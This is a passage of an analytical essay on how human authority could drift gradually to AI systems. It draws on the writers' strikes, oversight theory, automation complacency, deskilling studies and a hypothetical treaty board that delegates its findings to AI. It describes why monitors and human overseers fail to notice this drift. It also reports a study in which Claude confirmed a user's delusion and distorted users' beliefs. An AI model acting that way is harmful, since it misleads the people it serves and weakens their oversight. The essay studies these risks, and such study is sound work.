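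Shifting a burden can still be worthwhile. If a country has honest courts and a badly run market, it makes sense to rely more on the courts. The argument against doing so is strongest if all three systems are weakening at once, because then none of them is well placed to take on extra work.

Companies, governments and individuals all have incentives to use more AI, for different purposes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already resist some regulation to protect their future profits, and states compete in AI research for economic and strategic advantage. Some people are trying to make close relationships with AI more socially acceptable. Pressure to use more AI can therefore arise separately in the economy, government and culture, and does not have to spread from one to another.

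Competition within each system makes this worse. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, so firms face much the same choice as the three parties. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. That makes the replacement more likely and leaves fewer people able to do the work if a firm later wants people to do it again.

The argument depends mostly on this third reason, but similar incentives to adopt AI do not mean that everyone loses equally from it. A film studio and its writers may both find AI useful, but when scripts become cheaper, the studio saves money that the writers would have earned.

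### The writers who did resist

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers University. The Writers Guild of America was negotiating a new contract with an alliance of the major studios. The issues included AI, pay from streaming, and the number of writers on each show. The guild's members approved the resulting contract with 99% in favor (Michigan Public, 2023).

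The Writers Guild of America East's page *Artificial Intelligence* lists the contract's AI terms. AI does not count as a writer. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. The contract also keeps a studio from generating a rough script and then paying a writer only a rewrite fee to fix it. The studio has to treat that person as the script's first writer, with the pay and credit that go with it.

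All five parts of a check were present here. The writers could object to the studios' possible uses of AI, and they could easily see what they stood to lose. They had a motive to resist because their own income and credit were at stake. Their means was to stop working at a time when the studios could not easily replace them, and the remedy was a contract they could enforce. The contract also covered the whole alliance, so obeying it would not put a studio at a disadvantage to other members.

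But the contract does less about competition among writers. It lets a writer use AI if the studio consents. If writers who drafted with AI finished sooner and won more jobs, others would have a reason to do the same, even though no studio had required it. The listed terms would give the guild little to object to, because each writer would be choosing freely.

The 2023 contract also left open whether studios could let AI companies train systems on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that this was unlawful. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work. In November 2025 both unions joined a court brief supporting a ruling that AI training on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

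The next contract took only weeks to negotiate, as Fortune (2026) reported, and there was no strike. According to the summary from WGA (2026), the contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one about training. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must now notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The summary lists no power to refuse a licence and no guaranteed payment. According to the A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, the change would make licensing only slightly more burdensome for studios.

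The guild had other urgent problems in 2026. Fewer jobs and higher medical costs had strained its health fund, and the contract should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years. The vote was 4,282 to 456 in favour, according to WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

The writers therefore kept what they had won on AI and added a little. It is unclear whether they could have won more. The summary lists members' concessions on health coverage, including higher premiums and a higher earnings threshold to qualify, but it doesn't show whether the guild also dropped any demands on AI. The writers' bargaining power may decline. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as AI becomes an alternative to human workers. The new contract runs until 1 May 2030, and if studios can produce acceptable scripts without writers by then, a strike will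 threaten them much less than it did in 2023.

### When rivalry slows a drift, and when it speeds one up

A change to the three-party game shows why unequal losses matter. Suppose the third party's influence depends on its skill at drafting laws, so that it loses 6 instead of 2 each time any party delegates. Delegating would now leave it 2 worse off overall, so it keeps the work. If the other two delegate anyway, it ends at −16, and it would try very hard to prevent that.

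If the third party can block the other two from delegating, all three return to 0. Although it acts only to protect itself, it also helps the other two, which were each separately tempted to delegate and would have ended at −2. But if the third party can only refuse to join in, the other two will go ahead without it.

Rivalry can therefore slow a drift if at least one faction loses more from the transfer than it would gain by taking part. That faction must also notice the loss in time and be able to stop the others, as the writers did by striking. A rule that binds all the competitors helps them keep to the result.

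Rivalry speeds up the loss of authority when each faction gains an advantage by delegating and most of the harm falls on everyone, or on outsiders such as the investors. The pressure to delegate is greatest when a faction that refuses soon falls behind. It may last longer if someone who can influence the rules profits from the race, as the exchanges did.

The governments that signed the arms-control treaty could be in either position. If the agency's AI systems began to accept one government's accounts of its sites too readily, the others would complain to the board, and they would probably be good at finding evidence. But suppose each government starts using AI systems to prepare its own evidence and answer the agency's questions, because the systems can reply in hours and human analysts take weeks. A government that kept its analysts in charge would have little to accuse the others of,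 and it would have a strong reason to copy them because it would keep missing the chance to respond before the agency reached a finding.

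## Why watchful people miss a slow transfer

If officials do not defend their branch and rival parties copy one another, ordinary citizens may still object. Patrick Henry was counting on them when he told Virginians to suspect everyone who came near their liberty. But suspicion of people is little help against a loss that no one person is causing. To stop such a loss, people have to pay attention, remember how things used to be, complain, and agree that the complaint is serious. Any of these steps can fail even among people who are trying hard to be vigilant.

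### Waiting for someone to complain

By the early 1980s many political scientists believed that Congress neglected to supervise the agencies it had created. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics were looking for the wrong kind of supervision.

In one kind of oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, like a police patrol. It reads documents, commissions scientific studies, observes agencies in the field and holds hearings, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article. The other kind works like a fire alarm. Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, then waits to hear from them.

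Fire alarms require very little work from Congress, because the people affected by a decision watch for problems. A patrol mostly looks where nothing is wrong. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that relying on alarms need not mean Congress has abdicated, since an agency that expects complaints may behave well enough to avoid them. They call the people who raise alarms sentinels, as Madison did.

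But a fire alarm goes off only if somebody feels injured. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) examines agencies that hand out something people want, such as a benefit or a residence permit. An applicant who is wrongly refused will often complain, but one who is wrongly accepted has no reason to. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) gives the example of a guilty suspect, who will not point out that the police should have arrested him.

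Officials know this, so they are tempted to avoid complaints by giving people what they want. In Prendergast's model, an agency's best response to this temptation is to ignore some legitimate complaints and investigate more cases in which nobody complained. It then investigates more often but corrects fewer mistakes than an organisation whose customers can be trusted to report errors.

The treaty agency has the same problem. If its AI systems wrongly accuse a government of cheating, that government will protest within hours, but one they wrongly clear will keep quiet, and its rivals can object only if they have evidence of their own. Suppose the supplier adjusts the systems every year to reduce complaints. The systems would gradually clear more sites that they should have flagged, and the board would take the drop in complaints as a sign of improvement.

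The board's own loss of authority is even less likely to alarm anyone. Each vote to hand over more decisions saves board members time and gets governments their findings sooner. It may hurt a government that relies on a bad finding in ten years' time, and future board members who no longer know how to judge a site, but neither can complain now.

Someone might complain anyway, but it is hard to know whom to believe. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the groups that act as fire alarms are by definition affected by an agency's decisions, so their reports are not always credible. She expects the winners and losers from a regulation to hold more extreme views than Congress or the agency. At the treaty agency, the person most likely to object is an analyst whose contract lapsed when the AI systems took over her work. She may be right, but her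 lost contract gives the board an easy excuse to ignore her.

Cameron and Gordon reach a similar conclusion about elections. A challenger has every reason to search an incumbent's record for failures, but can tell voters a great deal only if they can check the claims with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call the claims fake. Voters can easily check whether a politician missed a vote, but it is much harder to check whether a board still really decides what it signs, because all the signatures are there.

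In some places hardly anyone is there to raise an alarm. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, that fewer watchdog groups follow them closely, and that the shrinking state press covers them less.

Police patrols do not have these problems, because they can start without a complaint. They may also be more common than the fire-alarm theory suggests. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had considered. But a patrol usually looks for an agency that has departed from what Congress wanted. If Congress agreed to every step of a transfer, a patrol could examine the agency thoroughly and find it doing what Congress wanted.

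### When the people affected are satisfied

The fire-alarm theory doesn't settle how people rate an arrangement that may be weakening their own judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on this from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic when they did the study.

They count a conversation as disempowering if it gives the user false beliefs about the world, leads him to value judgments that are not really his own, or gets him to act against his values. A transcript rarely shows what the user's values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these things. In one common pattern, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next one.

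The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude itself classified them, and on a test set more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion about being followed. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development.

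These are low rates, though a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily.

The ratings come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations in which users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

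The researchers then looked at cases where the harm seemed to have actually happened. When users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, approval was well below average. Many of these users said they regretted sending a message Claude had written, or that it didn't sound like them. But when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, approval was still above average. Complaining seems to work tolerably well for people who realise something has gone wrong, but people who hold a false belief usually don't realise it.

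One worry is that AI companies use people's approval to train their systems. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts and a preference model, a program trained to predict which responses people would prefer. For each prompt, they used the model to select the response it scored highest from up to 32 options. This barely changed the share of disempowering responses, so the preference model wasn't steering Claude either towards or away from them.

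The study has serious limits as evidence about oversight. People who bother to rate a conversation may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers saw single conversations, so they could not follow anyone's dependence as it grew. They also warn that deferring to somebody, or losing a skill, is not necessarily disempowering. (A driver who uses satellite navigation has lost little by being unable to steer by the stars.)

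The study's main limitation is that a man who asks an AI system to write to his girlfriend is not giving up a public office. The study supports the narrower claim that people can be pleased with an exchange that risks misleading them. Sharma and colleagues suspect that people could also get used to such harms gradually and notice them only once they depend on the technology, as with social media, but they cannot show this with their data.

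### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Even if some people notice a loss of authority and object to it, they will achieve little alone. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens.

In his game, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can respect the rights of both groups or violate them, and each group then decides whether to acquiesce or to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

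For example, suppose each group's rights are worth 10 to it. A successful violation lowers that group's payoff by 4, and taking part in a challenge lowers it by 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds. (These payoffs are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the ruler violates the rights of both groups at once, each group's payoff is as follows.

| | The other group acquiesces | The other group challenges |
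|---|---|---|
| This group acquiesces | 6 | 6 |
| This group challenges | 5 | 9 |

Each group should challenge the ruler if it expects the other to, and keep quiet otherwise. Either pattern can last, and if both groups keep quiet, the ruler gets away with a violation they both hate.

The ruler does better still by violating the rights of only one group. The other group keeps its 10 if it does nothing and ends up with 9 if it helps. It will help only if it expects to need the same help later and believes the first group would then remember.

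Weingast's solution is for the groups to agree beforehand on which acts count as violations, which a constitution can list. If the ruler knows that both groups will oppose him if he commits any of these acts, he is better off respecting the limits, so no outside enforcer is needed.

One of Weingast's examples is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Crown could act against the Whigs as long as the Tories supported it. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined to remove him, and the settlement that followed listed things a monarch must not do.

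Dragu and Polborn apply a related idea to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. An official is safer refusing an unlawful order if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. A human rights law can create that expectation if everyone knows roughly what is in it and knows that everyone else does too. Publicity for the law may therefore matter as well as its wording.

Small steps make this kind of coordination much harder. Let L be what a step takes from each group, c the cost of joining a challenge, and q the chance that the other group will join. When a step affects both groups, a challenge is worth joining only if

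qL > c

With the numbers above, L is 4 and c is 1, so a challenge is worthwhile for each group only if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to act. For a step that takes only 2, the threshold rises to 50%. For a step that takes 1 or less, a challenge isn't worthwhile even if the other group is certain to join. A ruler could therefore take the full 4 in eight steps of 0.5, and neither group would have a reason to challenge any of them.

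The groups could treat a small step as the first of many and resist as though the whole 4 were at stake. That is sensible, and roughly what people mean by defending a principle. But the groups still have to agree on which small steps to resist this way, and they take small steps of all kinds every week.

People find it easiest to agree on a line where something visibly changes. "A human decides every case" is an obvious line for the treaty agency's board, but the board crossed it, for good reasons, in its first vote. After that, 80% is no more natural a stopping point than 75%. A member who wants to stop at 80% has to persuade colleagues who would each choose a different number, and who may think this quarter's proposal is harmless.

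Weingast's model also has a ruler who breaks the rules. The treaty board broke no rule and took nothing from anybody, so its critics would have to agree to treat a lawful vote as a violation. That is harder to agree on than that the king may not imprison people without trial.

Still, an arbitrary line can work. The voting age is arbitrary, but everyone knows it and notices when somebody ignores it. The 15% cap on tariffs in the 1974 trade law is arbitrary too. The board could have chosen 80% and published it before its first vote, so that governments would have known when to object. Agreeing on a number later would have been harder because every member would already have known which decisions a limit would affect.

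### Compared with what?

Suppose the board does choose a number and installs an alarm that sounds when its share of decisions has fallen by more than 10%. As before, it hands over 5% of its remaining decisions each quarter.

If the alarm compares each quarter with the one before, it measures a fall of 5% every time and never sounds, even though the board has given up 87% of its decisions after ten years. If the alarm compares each quarter with the starting point, it measures a fall of 5% in the first quarter, 9.75% in the second and 14.3% in the third, when it sounds.

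| Quarter | Share of original decisions kept | Fall since the previous quarter | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 90.25% | 5% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 5% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 5% | 64% |
| 40 | 13% | 5% | 87% |

The two alarms use the same records and threshold and differ only in what they compare the present with. Even a slightly longer comparison may not help, because an alarm that compared the present with two quarters earlier would measure a fall of 9.75% every time and would never sound either.

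The board's response to the alarm also matters. If it holds a review in the third quarter, finds that the AI systems have worked well, and resets the starting point to the current level, the alarm will sound again three quarters later. If the board does this every time, it will hold 13 reviews in ten years, all of them perhaps reasonable, and still give up 87% of its decisions.

People change the starting point they measure from without holding a review. In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his profession treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. As a result, the profession gets used to the slow disappearance of species and sets its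 recovery targets too low.

Pauly thought that old anecdotes could help correct this. A colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s, had complained that bluefin tuna, which he could not sell, got tangled in his nets. A scientist who had seen only recent figures might not have guessed that tuna were ever a nuisance there.

The treaty agency could have the same trouble if its board members serve two-year terms. A member who joins at the start of the ninth year finds the board making 19% of the decisions it once made, and leaves when it makes 13%. She has seen a drop of about six percentage points and might reasonably describe her term as quiet.

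Pauly wrote his essay from his experience as a scientist and didn't measure how quickly people forget. Frances Moore and colleagues measured something close to this in their 2019 study, *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*. They collected more than two billion Twitter posts and compared how unusual the temperature was in different American counties with how much people there wrote about the weather.

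People posted about unusual temperatures at first, but less often when the same temperatures returned in later years. The researchers estimated that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years ago. They also found from the mood of the posts that people had not adapted, because extreme temperatures still made them less happy after they had stopped mentioning the weather.

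This finding applies only loosely to politics. A post shows what somebody thought worth mentioning that day, which may differ from what he would remember if asked. Weather also affects everybody directly, whereas most people never see who drafts an agency's findings. If the estimate did apply to the board, it would matter mainly for slower drifts. At 5% a quarter, the board keeps only about a third of its decisions after five years, and most people would notice. At 1% a quarter, it loses only 18% in five years, which could easily pass for ordinary variation, but after fifty years it would be down to the same 13%.

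Failures of comparison may also be easier to fix than the others. Nobody in Moore and colleagues' study had much reason to look up old temperatures, but a board that keeps minutes can find out in an afternoon what it decided in its first year, if a member thinks to ask.

### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

A board member may also read a draft finding and fail to see what is wrong with it. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this task for two decades. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for a target among other objects in a picture, much as an airport screener looks at a bag.

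Volunteers found about 93% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. They found only about 70% when 1% of the pictures contained one, even though the targets were no harder to see.

*How one block of trials influences the next* gives two reasons. People who seldom see a target start to need stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more real targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. They also stop searching sooner when they haven't found anything. Both habits are reasonable when nearly every picture is harmless.

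Professionals can miss rare things too, even when lives are at stake. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested clinicians who screen for breast cancer. They missed cancers when only 1% of the cases contained one, but found those same cancers when half did. The 50% condition was obviously an experiment, while in the 1% condition the clinicians believed that they were doing their normal work with real patients. If anything, that belief should have made them try harder.

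Other experiments have found the same effect in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards, and it has proved hard to reduce. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports that people missed targets more often when they were rare, whether or not the targets were threatening.

The effect probably carries over fairly well to a board member who reads one draft after another looking for a mistake. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets are present in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, and a good AI system's serious errors might be about as rare. The board member can also look at each draft for as long as she likes, which makes her more like a radiologist than like the volunteers in older vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research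 in medical image perception* notes that those volunteers were watching for signals that soon disappeared.

The effect also adds to the fall in attention described by Aghion and Tirole's model. Their overseer looked into 55% of cases with a mediocre delegate and 14.5% with a good one. Suppose she picks cases without knowing which contain errors, and finds 93% of the errors in those cases when errors are common but only 70% when they are rare. She then catches about 51% of all errors with the mediocre delegate and about 10% with the good one. She may still be better off with the good delegate, because there are fewer errors to catch, but she would probably miss a serious one.

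We learn much less from the rare-target experiments about whether a board member would notice her own loss of authority. The volunteers knew what they were looking for, and when a target was present, it was somewhere in the picture. No single draft shows that the board now makes 13% of the decisions it once made, so a member could find every error in every file she opened and still miss the change.

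### Relying on a system that works

People in the rare-target experiments had only one job, but overseers usually have several, which makes the problem worse. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews the research on how people supervise automated systems.

In a typical experiment, a volunteer steers a flight simulator by hand and manages its fuel while an automated system watches the engine gauges for faults. The volunteer is supposed to catch any faults the system misses. Volunteers catch far fewer of these when the system's reliability stays constant than when it varies. They do much better when watching the gauges is their only task.

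Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks neglects the one that seems to need no attention. Experts do this as well as novices, and simple practice does not fix it. The review also covers a related problem, automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. Training and instructions do not reliably prevent this bias. It affects teams as well as individuals, so a second board member is a weaker safeguard than she appears.

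The word "complacency" may be unfair. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that a person who rarely checks a reliable system may be checking it as often as he should, and will still miss some failures. Aghion and Tirole's overseer is in this position. We can't call someone complacent without knowing how often he should have checked.

A legislator has even more to do than the volunteer in the simulator, and the systems she oversees may be just as steady, so the conditions for complacency seem to exist in politics too. But a laboratory session usually lasts a few hours at most, and the volunteer has nobody to help him. A legislature can hire staff to watch a single agency full time, and journalists or employees may tell it about a failure it missed. The experiments therefore support the claim that part-time attention is unreliable more strongly than the claim that political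 institutions must rely on it.

### When the old threats become rare

The experiments described so far suggest that people overlook threats as they become rarer. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues reported the opposite in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. They showed people dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When they made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

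The same thing happened with more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject proposals they would have accepted before. It happened with the dots even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to resist it.

Rare threats can make people either too relaxed or too suspicious. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that which one happens may depend on feedback, at least when people don't know beforehand how common the targets are. People tend to miss rare targets when they learn after each answer whether they were right, but tend to broaden their idea of what counts as a target when they never find out.

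Political overseers rarely get quick feedback. A board that approves a bad finding may learn of its mistake years later or never. In this respect, Levari and colleagues' experiment resembles politics more than the search for rare targets does. So people in a country that has not had a coup for generations might start calling lesser abuses a seizure of power, including some that their grandparents would have ignored.

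This could help stop slow encroachments. If citizens treat a minor breach as a serious one, a would-be usurper can't get far by taking small steps, and the groups in Weingast's game may find it easier to justify a challenge. But constant suspicion produces false alarms. Cameron and Gordon describe research on judges who dissent to alert a higher court to a bad ruling. If a judge with extreme views dissents too often, the higher court may stop paying attention to her.

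Levari and colleagues' participants saw threats in more faces, but they were still looking for the same kind of danger. None of the experiments tested whether people on guard against one kind of danger begin to notice a different kind, and it seems doubtful that they would. Citizens watching for usurpers may come to suspect more and more officials without suspecting an arrangement that has no usurper in it. The treaty board could spend a whole meeting questioning its director about a harmless change to the travel budget, and then vote through the next 5% without discussion.

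## What people can still do when they object late

Suppose that at the start of the ninth year, a member of the treaty board reads the old minutes and finds that the board now makes 19% of the decisions it once made. She persuades her colleagues that they have lost something important. They have the right to take back all the decisions by a simple vote. But a check also needs means and a remedy, so the board must still be able to do the work, and there must be some step it can take that would return real authority.

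### Doctors working without their AI system

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. The clinics had joined a trial that switched the software on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

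The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet in use | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

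A manager who wondered in early 2022 whether the clinics still needed the software would probably have compared the last two rows and concluded that it was useful. But a few months earlier, the doctors had done better without any help than either row shows. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials of such software have the same flaw, because the unassisted doctors in them may already have been relying on it. The treaty board could make the same mistake if it tests its staff against the AI systems before taking work back, since the staff may lose partly because they have not done the work for years.

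The study has many limits. It compared two periods without random assignment, and the clinics did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more people from their waiting lists. A different mix of patients may explain part of the drop, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The largest falls were at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, which may have had an unusually good few months beforehand. The average number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, so it is unclear how much dangerous disease the doctors missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons to doubt that AI alone had caused the decline.

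A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. A newer trial is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better or worse than when they started.

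The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might disappear once the software is gone. Or perhaps the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software enough to lose anything, since it did not improve their results while they had it. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline in unassisted detection, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But that study ran for three years, and doctors may improve over that time for other reasons.

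If the loss is temporary, the treaty board can be more hopeful about staff who have been relying on the AI systems for a few months. The Norwegian result gives much less reason for hope about inspectors who have retired or successors who never learned the work.

### What pilots remember

Some skills last much longer than others. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising when something was wrong.

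Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recount that experiment in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They wondered whether automation had a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time, so they put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took the automation away piece by piece.

The pilots could still fly well by hand. Only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off, but when they flew this way on arrival at the airport, they left their assigned course in 1 of 48 cases. They held their speed and altitude a little less well.

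Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally plots the route, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, and three went below the published minimum altitude. They still remembered how to work the older navigation equipment, but they made errors because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next.

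Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong. Five of them never looked at the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed at once, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

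Somebody who objects late is in roughly this position. She can tell that something is wrong, but she can't work out what it is or what to do about it. The treaty board's members can still chair a meeting, read a draft and vote, so they would look competent to an outsider. But deciding whether a government has moved material between two sites is more like navigating without the computer.

The study measured what the pilots could do that day, with no earlier test and no comparison group who flew without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, which suggests that people might keep their skills by closely following what the automation does. But the study had only 16 pilots and found a simple correlation, so some people may just be less attentive, with or without a computer.

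Relearning takes time, which gives the board a reason to put it off. Suppose the board takes back a group of findings, and its staff at first catch 10 fewer errors a quarter than the AI systems did. They improve by 2 errors each quarter until they catch 10 more than the systems. The staff match the systems in the sixth quarter, but they do not make up for the additional errors they missed early on until the end of the eleventh. A member who voted for the change at the start of a two-year term would leave with 24 additional missed errors to explain.

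These numbers are invented, on the assumption that the staff would eventually do better than the systems. If the staff never did, the board would need another reason to take the work back, such as the risk that someone could tamper with the systems undetected.

### Powers that nobody has used for years

A power can also weaken because other people stop expecting anyone to use it. The Canadian constitution of 1867 lets the federal government cancel a provincial law, which it last did in 1943. The power is still in the text, but using it now would cause a constitutional crisis, much as a royal veto would in Britain.

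Lawyers sometimes call this a lapsed power. Richard Albert's *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014) describes a stronger version, in which a constitutional provision can stop binding politicians even though nobody has repealed it. In his account, politicians must knowingly leave the provision unused for a long time, and past and present politicians must have publicly rejected it.

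Neglect alone does not end a formal power under this definition. The treaty board has never rejected its power to overrule the AI systems. Its members mention the power in speeches, and the agency's brochures probably do too. So the board would keep its formal authority under Albert's test however long it went unused, and a lawyer could reassure the members that they had lost none of it.

The governments that signed the treaty might still react badly. Suppose one of them has received clean findings for eight years, and the board then rejects a draft that would have cleared it again. The government will say that the board has changed the rules, and that the systems have a better record than the board's nine members. It may be right about the record. The board could defend its decision more easily if it had overruled a draft every year or so, because everyone would then see rejections as normal.

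Disuse alone is weak evidence that a power has been lost, since a power can also work by deterrence, as Hamilton expected the veto to. A board that has not overruled a draft in years might have lost the ability to do so, or the suppliers might be careful because they think it would overrule a careless one. The member could not tell which from the minutes alone.

### Dismissing the director

The traditional remedies mostly remove people. Voters turn out a government, a board dismisses its director, and a legislature impeaches an official. The U.S. Constitution says that when the Senate convicts someone in an impeachment, it may remove him and bar him from future office, and may go no further. (The ordinary courts can still try him for a crime.)

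Removing the person in charge works well against usurpation. A general who has seized a country holds it because soldiers obey him and officials fear him, and much of that obedience and fear ends once he is gone. His successor may be just as bad, but at least people can contest who holds power again.

Suppose the treaty board dismisses its director. The AI systems still choose the sites, read the images and draft the findings. The new director has as few human analysts as the old one, and she depends on the drafts at least as much because she is new. If the old director had been altering the systems' instructions or refusing to pay for analysts, dismissing him would remove an obstacle, but the board would still have to rebuild the human analysis. Elections have the same limit if the winners consult the same systems as the losers did.

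The threat of dismissal can also deter people from grabbing power, but it does little when authority drifts away, because nobody is trying to take it.

The board could try to dismiss the AI systems instead. Cancelling the contract may be just as easy legally, but it would leave 81% of the board's original decisions with nobody ready to make them. The board could hire another supplier, the obvious way to fill the gap, but that would not return any decisions to the board. It could still be worthwhile if the first supplier had done bad work, and it would remind the second that it can be replaced too.

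### Would people let it get this far?

Perhaps the board's members are unusually passive, and real people would have objected years earlier. Jedlička's criticism of gradual scenarios suggests this. He says they leave out organised opposition, which he calls *countermobilisation*. His examples include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines two decades later. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better, since many of them are highly skilled professionals. He also cites reactance theory, a psychological theory that people who believe they are losing a freedom become motivated to get it back.

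Jedlička imagines society dividing into people whose livelihoods depend on AI and those it has pushed aside. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval that stops anyone from building it. He calls this a "social singularity".

One of his points is especially relevant to losses that nobody drives. When a company lays people off, he says, the real cause matters less politically than whom the public holds responsible. People may therefore blame an adversary even when there isn't one, which could trigger a traditional check that would otherwise go unused. But they will then probably ask for that adversary's removal, which may restore very little of the lost authority.

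Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact often didn't last, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. That would be a serious concession if people were meanwhile losing the skills they needed to take over afterwards, whereas the textile workers who broke machines still knew how to make cloth.

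His critics would also ask what triggers the resistance. People show reactance only when they perceive a threat to their freedom, but the users in Sharma and colleagues' study often rated the riskier conversations more highly.

### What set off the objections of 2026

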